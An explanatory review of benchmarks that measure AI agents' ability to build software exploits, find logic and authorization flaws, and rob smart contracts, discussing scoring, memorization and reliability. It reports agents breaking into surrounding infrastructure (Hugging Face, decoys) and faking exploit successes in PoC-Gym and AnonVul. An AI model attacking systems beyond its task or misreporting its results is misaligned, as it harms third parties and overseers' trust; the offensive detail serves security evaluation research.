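These percentages measure something different from Mythos Preview's 18 bugs out of 41. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the score adds up the capabilities the model demonstrated across five attempts per bug. A model can therefore earn much of the score without completing many exploits, and we can't tell from the 78.5% how many Sol completed. A perfect score means the model demonstrated every capability, but it could still have failed up to four of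 the five attempts on each bug.

The bugs are also public, so Astra's training data may have included them. Gooding reports that on one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, but recalled a different known bug in the same version and used it to run its code. Success from memory is weaker evidence of how the model would do against a bug that nobody has described.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it. Memory of the older bugs may explain part of the drop from 100%, but the newer bugs may also be harder. The scoring may differ too, because OpenAI describes the second result as a rate of running code, not a total of capabilities. OpenAI also reports that Astra did much better than Sol on the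 newer bugs with far fewer tokens, so memory of old bugs can't fully explain its lead. During the test, Astra found two more V8 bugs that nobody had known about and used them in an exploit.

### ExploitGym: 898 bugs and a secret flag

ExploitBench covers a single program in great depth. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software, with 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent gets an input that triggers the bug, a description and the source code, but normally not the patch. It has two hours to turn the input into an exploit. Many of the bugs come from CyberGym, where the agent's task is to produce the kind of triggering input that ExploitGym provides.

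An agent proves success by submitting a flag, as in capture-the-flag exercises. Each target gets a new flag, and an agent that submits the right one has almost certainly run code with privileges it shouldn't have. The flag doesn't show which bug the agent used, so another AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit relied on the assigned bug. Wang and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if it passes both checks.

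The main experiment switched off the targets' standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory and the V8 sandbox. A follow-up experiment repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the assigned bug | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
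| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). With the defences on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but Mythos Preview still got past widely used protections for 45 real bugs, within two hours for each. Wang and colleagues report that the agents did this by using known weaknesses in the defences, as Heelan had found with QuickJS.

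As in CyberGym-E2E, agents often succeeded with a bug other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags that way, and Mythos Preview captured 69. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw near the assigned bug. Less often, it decided that the assigned bug was useless and searched the program for a new one. The judge rejects these attempts so that models are compared on the same bugs.

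Lee and Brumley object to AI judges because they add errors and bias. In ExploitGym, the judge can't award success to an agent that failed to get the flag, which limits the effect of its errors. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human reviewers on 58 attempts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the human reviewers' verdicts every time, while one based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two exploits that used unrelated bugs. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's attempts, so that model's total of 157 may be slightly too high.

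On V8 with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs (44%) but on only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 (9%). Neither percentage is a general measure of how well the model exploits V8, because the benchmarks use different bugs and test them under different conditions. ExploitBench gives the model the patch and reports the best of three attempts, while ExploitGym withholds the patch and allows one attempt. ExploitGym also includes many bugs found by an automatic fuzzer, which Wang and colleagues note are often harder to exploit than bugs reported by people.

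Raising the time limit from two hours to six helped only the stronger model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour and stayed at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still completing new ones after two hours, with no clear plateau. This fits Heelan's first condition, that the model must be capable enough to use a larger budget to search more widely.

The flag can confirm success, but it also can't show that a task is impossible. Some of the 898 bugs may allow no exploit, and Wang and colleagues have no complete list of solutions, so an agent that has failed for two hours can't tell whether to continue. Opus 4.7 often concluded early that a bug was not exploitable and gave up, which may be why it scored lower than the older Opus 4.6. An agent that gives up can miss an exploit that is hard to find. For example, one input in the benchmark crashed only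 the version of V8 that developers use for testing. In the normal version, it produced a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying mistake in the code, found another way to trigger it that did misuse memory in the normal version, and captured the flag. That exploit stopped working when the researchers switched the defences back on.

An agent can also attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. It later built a simulated version of the test from the hardest tasks, with decoys to detect attempts to break into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards removed, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A check by effect works only if the agent can't produce the effect, or obtain the secret, without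 solving the task.

### When the agent reports its own success

ExploitBench and ExploitGym keep the evidence out of the agent's control. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when the agent has that control. They asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b (a small OpenAI model that anyone can download) to write proofs of concept for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Each proof was a program that attacked the project, tested for the expected effect, and printed a marker if the effect occurred. The agent therefore wrote both the attack and most of the check, and it could revise the program up to ten times after seeing the result.

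Across 338 runs, 116 proofs passed. The researchers reran those 116, recorded which lines of code they executed, and compared those lines with the known location of each vulnerability. Only 65 had reached the vulnerable code, so at least 44% of the apparent successes were invalid. The true share may be higher, since a proof can reach the vulnerable code without exploiting it. An earlier version of the paper gave a figure of 71.5%, based on manual inspection, but that figure is less clear than the 44% because the paper described in two different ways what it was a percentage of.

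In one false success, the vulnerability lets a malicious archive place files outside the folder into which the project unpacks it. Instead of calling the project's unpacking function, the agent wrote its own function with the same flaw and attacked that. In another, the proof was supposed to create a file by injecting a command into the project's input, but the agent created the file through a legitimate function, and the test for the file passed. In a third, the program printed a success message even when its own test had failed.

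Gezgin and colleagues made the check stricter in some runs by giving the agent a likely path through the project's code and requiring the proof to reach the end of it. The invalid share was 33% with this requirement and 58% without it. The path was sometimes wrong, which explains some of the remaining errors. The agent also had more information in the stricter runs, so the requirement may not account for the whole difference. Iyengar's reasoning about false positives implies that an agent accepting any passing proof would be right at most 56% of the time overall, however many attempts it made.

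The models in the *PoC-Gym* experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may cheat less often. But *AnyPoC* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test on bug reports for large programs such as Chromium and Firefox. Researchers checked every proof by hand, and about half of the candidate proofs from ordinary agents were invalid. A system with stricter validation produced almost no invalid ones. An attacker can also validate proofs more strictly, and has good reason to, because a proof that attacks the agent's own copy of a function is useless against a real target.

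### Solved once and solved every time

Even a valid exploit may not work every time it is run. Benchmark scores often leave out both how often an agent manages to build an exploit and how often the finished exploit works.

If the agent works offline, its failures use up only time and tokens, so "solved at least once" is a fair measure of what an attacker can get from it. That measure is misleading for attacks on a live target. Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios and reports that it solved nine at least once, but had an average success rate of 59%. If an agent had a 59% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, it would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 7% chance of succeeding in all five.

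ExploitBench's headline results count what a model achieved at least once across its attempts. On the 18 bugs where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it succeeded in a median of two out of three attempts. ExploitGym gave each agent one attempt per task, so its results can't show how often an agent would succeed if it repeated a task.

Measuring an exploit's reliability takes many runs, because a single success shows only that the exploit can work. Even if it works in nine of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. An exploit that works only 55% of the time would still succeed at least nine times in about one of every 40 sets of ten runs. An attacker who expects a 90% chance of success on the real target may therefore have only slightly more than a 50% chance.

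A series of runs without failures isn't conclusive either. If an exploit fails 10% of the time, the chance of 30 clean runs is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Thirty successes are good evidence against failure rates above roughly 10%, but they can't rule out a 5% failure rate. To rule out failure rates above 1% with the same confidence, the attacker needs about 300 runs without a failure.

ExploitBench requires an exploit to succeed in three rounds, which filters out the least reliable exploits but still lets some unreliable ones pass. An exploit that works half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three independent rounds. Agents can submit as often as they like and keep any credit they earn, so if they submitted that exploit ten times, it would have a 74% chance of passing at least once. Lee and Brumley don't claim to measure reliability in the field. They expressly exclude cases where the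 attacker is unsure of the target's version, or where the target's memory is in a different state from the test machine's.

An agent could do this testing quickly on a private copy. ExploitBench's grader starts V8 twelve times for each submission and usually finishes within seconds, so 300 runs would take minutes. The agent can therefore check reliability on the copy automatically and accurately, though more slowly than it can check for a single success. However, the confidence interval applies only to the conditions of the test. If the real target runs a different version or is busier than the copy, the 300 clean runs may be very weak evidence that the exploit will work reliably there.

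The Linux kernel is a good example because it serves every program on the machine from shared pools of memory, called the heap, whose contents change constantly. An exploit may depend on two pieces of data lying next to each other in a pool, and an unrelated program can disturb that arrangement at any time. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason kernel exploits are so hard for AI agents, along with bugs that depend on exact timing and the large differences between kernel versions. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 kernel bugs, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one.

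Specialists also misjudge reliability when they don't measure it. In *Playing for K(H)eaps*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) interviewed kernel security experts about the methods they used to make exploits more stable, then tested those methods on 17 real exploits. Many of the experts' beliefs about which methods worked were wrong. The researchers used the results to develop a new method, and combining it with existing ones raised the success rate by an average of 135.53% relative to the original exploits, enough to take an exploit from 30% to about 70%. They report that this combination outperformed the stabilisation work of professional security researchers by 67.86%.

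In their years of experience, the experts had presumably seen many exploits succeed and fail, but everyday experience gives poor feedback when so many individual runs succeed or fail by luck. An AI agent that keeps a change after one successful run would make the same mistake. It needs to run the exploit many times before and after each change, and smaller improvements take more runs to detect. For instance, it would need about 200 runs of each version to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 90% with reasonable confidence.

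Repeated runs on a copy can't correct for a copy that differs from the target in some important way. Gooding describes one of OpenAI's own tests, in which the model Astra spent 29 hours finding new bugs in a browser and building an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The investigators then discovered that their test version lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit. It could do so offline because anyone can obtain the official release. An attacker who doesn't know which version a company runs, or how its administrators have configured it, may learn of such a difference only when the exploit fails on the company's machine.

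## Finding logic and authorization flaws: the AnonVul benchmark

A sanitizer works on almost any C program because it enforces a rule that all C programs share. Other vulnerabilities break rules that apply to fewer programs. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts vulnerabilities into three tiers by how specific the broken rule is to one application. The lowest tier contains faults in how a program uses memory or runs several tasks at once. In the middle tier, the program misuses a component that many applications have, such as a database, the file system or a shell. The top tier consists of logic flaws, including authorization flaws, in which the program breaks a rule that its own developers chose, for example that customers may see only their own invoices. The paper's benchmark, AnonVul, tests whether AI agents can find these logic flaws.

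### One check for each class of flaw

In the middle tier, a researcher can write one check for a whole class of flaws and reuse it on every application. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) does this for four classes of flaw in packages of reusable JavaScript code. One class is path traversal, where an attacker tricks a program into opening a file it shouldn't. The researchers plant a file, and an exploit passes if it reads and prints the contents. Another is code injection, where the attacker gets the program to run their text as code. To pass, the exploit must call a marker function the researchers defined beforehand.

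Their system, LLMVD.js, runs on OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini model. It reads a package's source code, lists possible flaws, writes exploits for them and runs them against the checks. On 517 packages with publicly known flaws, it produced a passing exploit for 490. The researchers then reviewed the exploits by hand and accepted those for 433 packages (84%). The best of three older analysis tools exploited under 22% when it also had to search whole packages. LLMVD.js cost about nine cents per package.

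These checks confirm that an effect occurred, but an outside attacker might not be able to cause it. Across 776 packages with known flaws, including a private collection, Ni and colleagues rejected the passing exploits for 69. In 34 of these, the exploit gave the package one of JavaScript's built-in objects, which an attacker normally can't supply. Others replaced a built-in function or called internal code that the package doesn't offer to its users, much like the false successes in *PoC-Gym*.

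Exploits that passed the checks were valid much less often on new software. Ni and colleagues took 260 packages published or updated in December 2025 that contained suspicious code patterns. LLMVD.js produced passing exploits for 84 of them, but only 36 were valid. For path traversal, 37 passed and 6 were valid. The valid share of passing exploits was 88% on the public benchmarks and 43% on the new packages. Iyengar's formula predicts a drop of this kind even if the check itself is equally good. Many of the new packages probably had no flaw to find, so false positives would make up more of the passing exploits. Ni and colleagues add that their review was strict and may have rejected some real vulnerabilities.

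### The same reply to a permitted and a forbidden request

For the top tier, Yang and colleagues give the example of Graylog, a program that organisations use to collect and search their computers' logs. A user with read-only rights can create an access token, a string that works like a password, but should only be able to create one for their own account. Each request to create a token specifies the account the token is for. In versions 6.2.0 to 6.2.3, the server checked whether the user was allowed to create tokens, but not whether they were allowed to create one for that account. A read-only user could therefore get a token for an administrator's account and act as the administrator.

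The server reports success and returns a token no matter which account the user names. To recognise the attack, a check needs the identity of the requester, the account the token belongs to, and the rule that forbids this combination.

AnonVul's check for this flaw uses a record of everything the agent sends to the application to determine which user was logged in and which account the new token belongs to. It reports success only if the two differ, the user had no permission, and the server issued a real token.

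### How AnonVul builds and tests its checks

Yang and colleagues had to write a check like this for every flaw. They started from advisories published between January 2025 and March 2026 about open-source software. For each flaw, they wrote, with help from Claude models, a specification of who the attacker is, what the attacker may do, what the application should protect, and which effect counts as a violation. Human reviewers compared each specification with the advisory, the patch and the code.

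The specification determines the check. In 59 cases, the check mainly compares the application's stored data before and after the attempt. In another 59, it tests whether a reply contains protected content, and in the remaining 14 it detects some other event. The agent can't see the specification or the check.

The researchers then tested each check by running a known exploit on the vulnerable and patched versions. The check had to report success only on the vulnerable one. CyberGym uses this comparison as its single rule for grading every bug, whereas AnonVul uses it to validate checks that each work for only one flaw. AnonVul's checks also had to not report success during normal use or, where it made sense, during attempts with the wrong user, the wrong object or an unfinished procedure. Yang and colleagues later reviewed all the agents' attempts and found no wrong verdicts, though they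 note that this doesn't prove the checks are error-free.

The final benchmark has 132 of the 154 candidate flaws. The researchers dropped seven that needed licensed or proprietary features and 15 that lacked public evidence. Their work shows that an accurate check for a logic flaw is possible, but they could write these checks only because they already knew the flaws, and an attacker looking for an unknown flaw lacks that knowledge.

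### What the agents found

Each agent received a running application, an account on it and an instruction to look for logic flaws. The agent had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. Six agents each made two attempts at every flaw, one without the source code and one with it.

| Model | Without source code | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
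| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

Together, the agents found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once. Their success rate was 9 percentage points higher on authorization flaws than on the rest, and about 12 points lower on flaws that involved the order of steps in a procedure than on all others. No agent found any of the flaws that required interpreting meaning or context.

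These scores are lower than the results on memory bugs partly because of what the graders could count. In CyberGym-E2E, which also gave agents no description of the bug, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 65.9% to 22.2% when only the intended bug counted. In AnonVul, the same model found the intended flaw in 25.0% of its attempts with source code, with less time and half the money. The benchmarks are too different for a close comparison, especially since CyberGym-E2E also required a patch, but GPT-5.4 did not do clearly worse on logic flaws when both benchmarks counted only the intended flaw.

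Each of AnonVul's checks detects only the flaw it was written for, whereas a sanitizer can confirm a memory bug that the evaluators didn't know about. On one task using the code-hosting program Gitea, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but received no credit because none was the target. The 23.11% is therefore the best agent's rate of finding one particular flaw, and an attacker who would accept any flaw might do better.

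The scores are also uncertain because the researchers ran each task only once in each setting. When they repeated ten successful and ten failed attempts, five of the successes became failures and the other fifteen results did not change. They chose the repeats to include those five reversals, so the result shows that chance affects the scores but doesn't show by how much.

### Larger budgets and missing feedback

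Yang and colleagues tested whether the limits had held the agents back by picking ten flaws that no agent had found and allowing 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. They added GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to the original six models. Only 8 of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, finding three of the ten flaws. The providers' safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including all 20 by Astra, so AnonVul provides no evidence about what that model can do.

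The extra budget explains at most three of the eight successes, because the other five finished within the original limits. Four of the eight came from Sol, which was not included in the main test. In one failed attempt, Sol spent the full hour and $27.62 testing ideas about password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication, none of which led to the flaw.

Heelan's conditions may explain this. A larger budget lets an agent test more ideas, but without a check on partial progress it can't tell which idea to pursue. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers had selected the ten flaws for being unsolved. A larger budget might help more on ordinary logic flaws.

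A more direct test would give only some agents access to AnonVul's check. Yang and colleagues mention that, when feedback was switched on, the agent received confirmation once the target effect had occurred. They don't specify which experiments used this feedback, and they report no comparison of results with and without it. The confirmation could keep an agent from stopping at a false success, but because it comes only after a real one, it wouldn't help the agent decide where to look.

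### What a product name gives away

All the flaws in AnonVul are public, so a model's training data may describe them. To make recall harder, Yang and colleagues removed names, version numbers and other identifying details from the applications. Graylog, for example, became "operations-console". They then restored the products' identities for 20 flaws, chosen to include both successes and failures, and ran the six agents again. Successes rose from 51 of 240 attempts (21.25%) to 98 (40.83%).

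Successes on the file-sharing program Copyparty rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. But a program's name could mislead an agent. When Kimi K2.6 knew it was examining Gitea, it spent its attempt on old, unrelated vulnerabilities. Overall, 64 attempts changed from failure to success and 17 from success to failure.

The increase has at least two possible causes. A model might remember the published flaw. It might also know how the product works and what each kind of user is supposed to do. Only the second kind of knowledge would help it find new flaws. In 24.2% of the attempts with names, the agent referred to past vulnerabilities or to flaws it expected in that product, so recall played some part. But in the Copyparty attempt that the researchers describe, the agent remembered one of the program's search functions and found the flaw through it.

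Attackers usually know which product they are attacking, so the higher rate may be more realistic for popular software. The lower rate is a better guide to an application that a company has written for itself, because a model will have read little or nothing about it. Disguise had almost no effect on LLMVD.js, which produced valid exploits for 108 of 143 packages before Ni and colleagues changed the names and formatting, and for 107 afterwards. That experiment used a different model and a different kind of disguise, but the contrast makes sense because an agent needs some idea of an access rule to recognise that it is broken, whereas it can look for path traversal without knowing what a package is for.

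### Guessing the rule and judging the result

Yang and colleagues sorted the 1,353 failed attempts in the main test by cause. The most common cause, at 34.59%, was that the agent didn't work out the rule the application was supposed to enforce. This accounted for 59.1% of the failures of Opus 4.8, the best model. The target flaw in Gitea let a collaborator with read-only access see a software release that the owner had not yet published. The difficult part was realising that the collaborator should not see the release, since exploiting the flaw took a single ordinary request. Only 4 of 12 attempts succeeded.

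In another 14.41% of failures, the agent misjudged its own results. On one task, MiniMax M2.5 concluded that it had reached a protected page because the server returned a success code, although the page displayed "401 Unauthorized". On another, the same model submitted a proof that printed "VULNERABILITY CONFIRMED" when the replies looked like failures.

The agents were unreliable judges of whether they had found a flaw. Opus 4.8 submitted a proof in 48.5% of its attempts, and 47.7% of those proofs demonstrated the target flaw. MiniMax M2.5 submitted a proof in 45.5% of its attempts, and 10.0% of those demonstrated the target flaw. Some of the other proofs may have demonstrated a different genuine flaw, so the agents may have been right more often than these percentages suggest.

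A sanitizer can do most of this judging for memory bugs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, all of them genuine. They say they can't get this near-perfect validation for logic flaws, because the program never takes an easily recognised forbidden action.

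Anthropic nevertheless claims that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. As evidence, the company cites several kinds of logic flaw the model found in web applications, including ways to log in without a password and to gain an administrator's rights. Anthropic gives no success rate or false-positive rate for these findings, and at the time it could not publish the details because the flaws were unpatched. The examples show that the model can find such flaws, but the claim that it does so reliably rests on Anthropic's judgment.

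Anthropic has since published some details on a dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models have found. On 2 November 2026, it listed 95 vulnerabilities from the public CVE catalogue. Anthropic labels 65 of them as reads or writes outside a buffer or as uses of memory the program had already released. It labels only five as broken authorization or bypassed authentication. This doesn't prove that the models are worse at finding authorization flaws, since the mix depends on which projects Anthropic searched and which flaws it has been able to disclose. Carlini and colleagues also say they concentrated on memory bugs, as CyberGym's researchers had done, partly because these are easy to verify.

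### When somebody states the rule in advance

Agents have done better when a person gave them a goal that already contained the rule. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used AI models to search for misconfigurations in a separate copy of its own research platform that held no real data. In one part, an agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

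One model used less than £150 worth of tokens to find a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The task already ruled out researchers seeing each other's data, so the agent didn't have to guess whether this was allowed, and reaching the data was good evidence of success.

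AISI also asked a coding agent to review the source code for security problems without carrying out an attack. This produced the most reports of serious flaws and the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and some were already prevented by other parts of the code. The review was the easiest method to set up but took the most human time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the reports.

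The other case comes from Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. It studied the relevant parts of the system, tried the attack on the databases of apps it controlled, and confirmed that the exploit worked before using it on the target message.

Astra therefore built its own check and used it in an offline search. But the phone's designers had already separated permission to read messages from permission to change them, so the model didn't have to infer that rule from how an unfamiliar application behaved. Irregular also gave the model an objective that a machine could verify. Each case is a single success that the testers chose to publish, and neither gives a success rate that can be compared with AnonVul's.

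### Can an agent build its own check?

Once an agent has guessed a rule, it can often write a test for it. Suppose it suspects that one customer of a web shop can read another's invoices. It can create two accounts, put a unique string in an invoice on the first, and try to read the string from the second. If the string appears, the second account can read the first account's data. The string works much like the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise, except that the attacker plants it.

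*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) uses two or more accounts in this way to test web services automatically. On an artificial recruitment service, the tool found every planted flaw that let one user read another's data, and it raised no false alarms on a secured version. Barach built both the tool and the service, so the result shows that the method can work but not how well it would work on real applications.

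Unauthorized changes to data are harder to check than unauthorized reads. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) uses a planted marker to detect unauthorized reads but needs separate checks for unauthorized writes, because comparing the server's replies can't show whether a forbidden change happened. The tester has to look at the data itself, for instance by logging in as its owner. A test that deletes data can also ruin the next test. In one AnonVul attempt, GLM 5.2 tried to test whether one user could delete another's passkey (a digital key that replaces a password), but it had already deleted the passkey from the owner's account.

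In 24.24% of the failures in AnonVul's main evaluation, the agent failed to carry out or sustain a proper test. In the web shop Spree, GLM 5.2 found the code that handles orders, then spent 106 actions requesting orders with numbers it had made up. It never tried placing an order as one guest and reading it as another. In the source code of the automation tool n8n, Kimi K2.6 noticed that the function for stopping a task didn't check who owned the task, but it never tested whether one user could stop another's.

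The experiment with product names suggests that these practical problems remain when agents have a better idea of the rule. Of the 142 failures with names visible, only 4.9% happened because the agent failed to work out the rule, while 47.9% happened because it failed to carry out the test. These figures cover only 20 flaws, and the 47.9% may be too high because Yang and colleagues put some poorly documented failures in that group by default.

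A test is also unreliable if it is based on the wrong rule. If the web shop deliberately lets colleagues from the same company see each other's invoices, the planted string will appear although nothing is wrong. *Anota* (2025) avoids this problem by relying on a person who knows the rule to write it into the program. The system then turns any violation into a crash, which an ordinary fuzzer can detect. This makes a logic flaw about as easy to recognise as a memory bug.

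An agent with the source code can try to infer the rule from it. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and Melo, 2026) tested such a system on 30 published access-control flaws. The system found 19, and for 17 of those it also recognised that the patched version was safe. A second language model, which could also be wrong, confirmed only 51% of everything the system reported. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) limits the language model's role further. The model lists where a web application accesses data and which checks protect each access. A conventional program then decides whether the code ties the user to the data on every path, so the model cannot confirm its own guesses.

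An attacker doesn't always need the rule about what the developers meant to allow, because sometimes it is enough to know whether the result is useful. In the Graylog case, an attacker could run a private copy of the program and see whether the new token gave access to an administrator's functions. This check would work for flaws that give the attacker obvious new powers. It would be less help with the unpublished release in Gitea, which looks like any other release to someone who doesn't know that it should be hidden.

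Attackers can't get a private copy of most applications that companies write for their own use. They may be able to open two accounts on the live service, but every test then reaches the company's servers. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system raised no alerts, but a more advanced one flagged the agent's repeated attempts to take on other identities.

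## Finding flaws in smart contracts: a logic error with a money balance as its check

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The contract holds digital money and pays it out according to its code, without a bank or clerk approving each payment.

Attackers rarely need a memory bug to rob a smart contract. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu, 2025) cites research that attributes the vast majority of losses from real attacks to logic errors. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 541 past attacks by cause. In 32% of them the contract's own arithmetic or bookkeeping was wrong, and in 23% it relied on a price that the attacker could distort. Missing access control accounts for 18%, and inputs that the contract failed to check for 17%. Another 9% are reentrancy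 flaws, where the attacker calls the contract again before it has finished updating its records. Missing access control let an attacker make $8.6 million from the cryptocurrency SafeMoon in 2023. Anyone could destroy tokens in anyone else's account because the contract didn't check who was making the request.

The contract runs normally during such an attack, just as Graylog did when it handed out the wrong access token. But contracts have an automatic check that most web applications lack. Anyone can copy the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, including every contract and the money in it, and run transactions on the copy. The same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result, so an attack that makes the attacker richer on the copy would have done so on the real blockchain at that moment.

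Web applications and smart contracts therefore have the same kind of flaw, but only smart contracts have a general check for whether an attack succeeded. Comparing the two is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether the check matters, though they also differ in other ways.

### Three coins in, four coins out

Suppose a contract pools its users' money and gives them shares in return. The pool holds 1,500 coins and has issued 1,000 shares, so a share is worth 1.5 coins. The contract handles only whole coins and shares. It should round every payment down, in the pool's favour, but the programmer made it round withdrawals up.

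An attacker pays in 3 coins and receives 2 shares. Cashing in one share should pay 1.5 coins, which the contract rounds up to 2. The remaining share is now worth 1.4995 coins, and the contract again pays 2. The attacker has paid in 3 coins and taken out 4, and the pool is down to 1,499 coins. After 500 repetitions, the attacker has gained 500 coins. A share is then worth exactly one coin, so the contract no longer rounds up the payout.

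Every number in this example is valid, and each withdrawal looks like any other. Finding the flaw by reading the code requires knowing that the contract should round down at this point. AnonVul's agents often failed to work out the rule, but here an agent can watch the balance and notice that 4 is more than 3 before it knows which rule the contract has broken.

Real contracts count in far smaller units, so a single rounding error gains almost nothing, and transaction fees may exceed the gain unless the attacker can multiply it. Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe an attacker who did so in November 2025, using a rounding error in Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, to steal more than $120 million.

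### SCONE-bench: grading by stolen money

Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench in December 2025 as part of a joint project between Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. It contains 405 contracts that attackers stole from between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets the source code, a private copy of the blockchain, a million units of the blockchain's own currency as capital, and 60 minutes. Without being told what the flaw is, it has to write a script that makes money from the contract.

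The grader runs the script and passes it if the agent's balance has risen by at least 0.1 units. This threshold excludes tiny profits from ordinary trading. The agent can run its script on the copy and check its balance any number of times, so it has practically the same check as the grader.

Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The models may have remembered some of the attacks, which are public, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. Because Opus 4.5's training data ended later, only 20 of the 34 counted for it, and it exploited 13 of them (65%). A year earlier, the success rate on such contracts was 2%.

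The researchers prefer to report the money taken because attackers care about money. This measure also shows differences that a success rate does not. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited a contract called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 went on to drain every trading pool that contained the vulnerable token. However, the total depends heavily on which contracts are in the sample, because two of the 19 account for 92% of the value that agents took.

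Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, repeated the test in May with 12 contracts whose attacks became public after 1 January 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, gaining $35 million in total. No other Anthropic model in the comparison did. The sample is small, so a model that could exploit 80% of such contracts would still have about a 7% chance of a perfect score.

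### Searching 2,849 contracts for unknown flaws

Like a sanitizer, the balance also works as a check when nobody knows whether a contract has a flaw. Xiao and colleagues selected 2,849 token contracts that developers had put on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. These were the ones with public source code, recent trades, at least $1,000 available for trading and no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each made one attempt at every contract, in simulation.

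Both models found the same two flaws. One contract had a function that was meant to show users what reward they would earn, but each call also credited the caller with extra tokens. The other contract collected fees for the creators of new tokens, and if a creator hadn't named a recipient, anyone could claim the fees. This is an authorization flaw, but checking the balance was enough to detect it, without anyone stating who was entitled to the money. Four days after the agents found this flaw, a real attacker also found it and took about $1,000.

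GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two exploits worth $3,694, for a profit of $218 before wages. Xiao and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is fair because missing either flaw would have meant a loss. They expect costs to fall as models improve and attackers learn to skip unpromising contracts. The check's value lies more in the human effort it saved than in the $218. A reviewer had two working exploits to examine instead of a long list of suspected flaws like the one from AISI's code review.

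### EVMbench: detecting, patching and exploiting

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, scores agents separately on detecting, patching and exploiting flaws in smart contracts. Most of the flaws it uses come from contests in which human auditors compete to find problems in a contract's code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) explains how each task is graded. In detection, the agent writes a report and earns credit for each flaw the auditors had found. In patching, it must remove the flaw without breaking the contract. In exploitation, it must drain a contract's funds on a private blockchain, and the grader replays its transactions to check whether the money moved.

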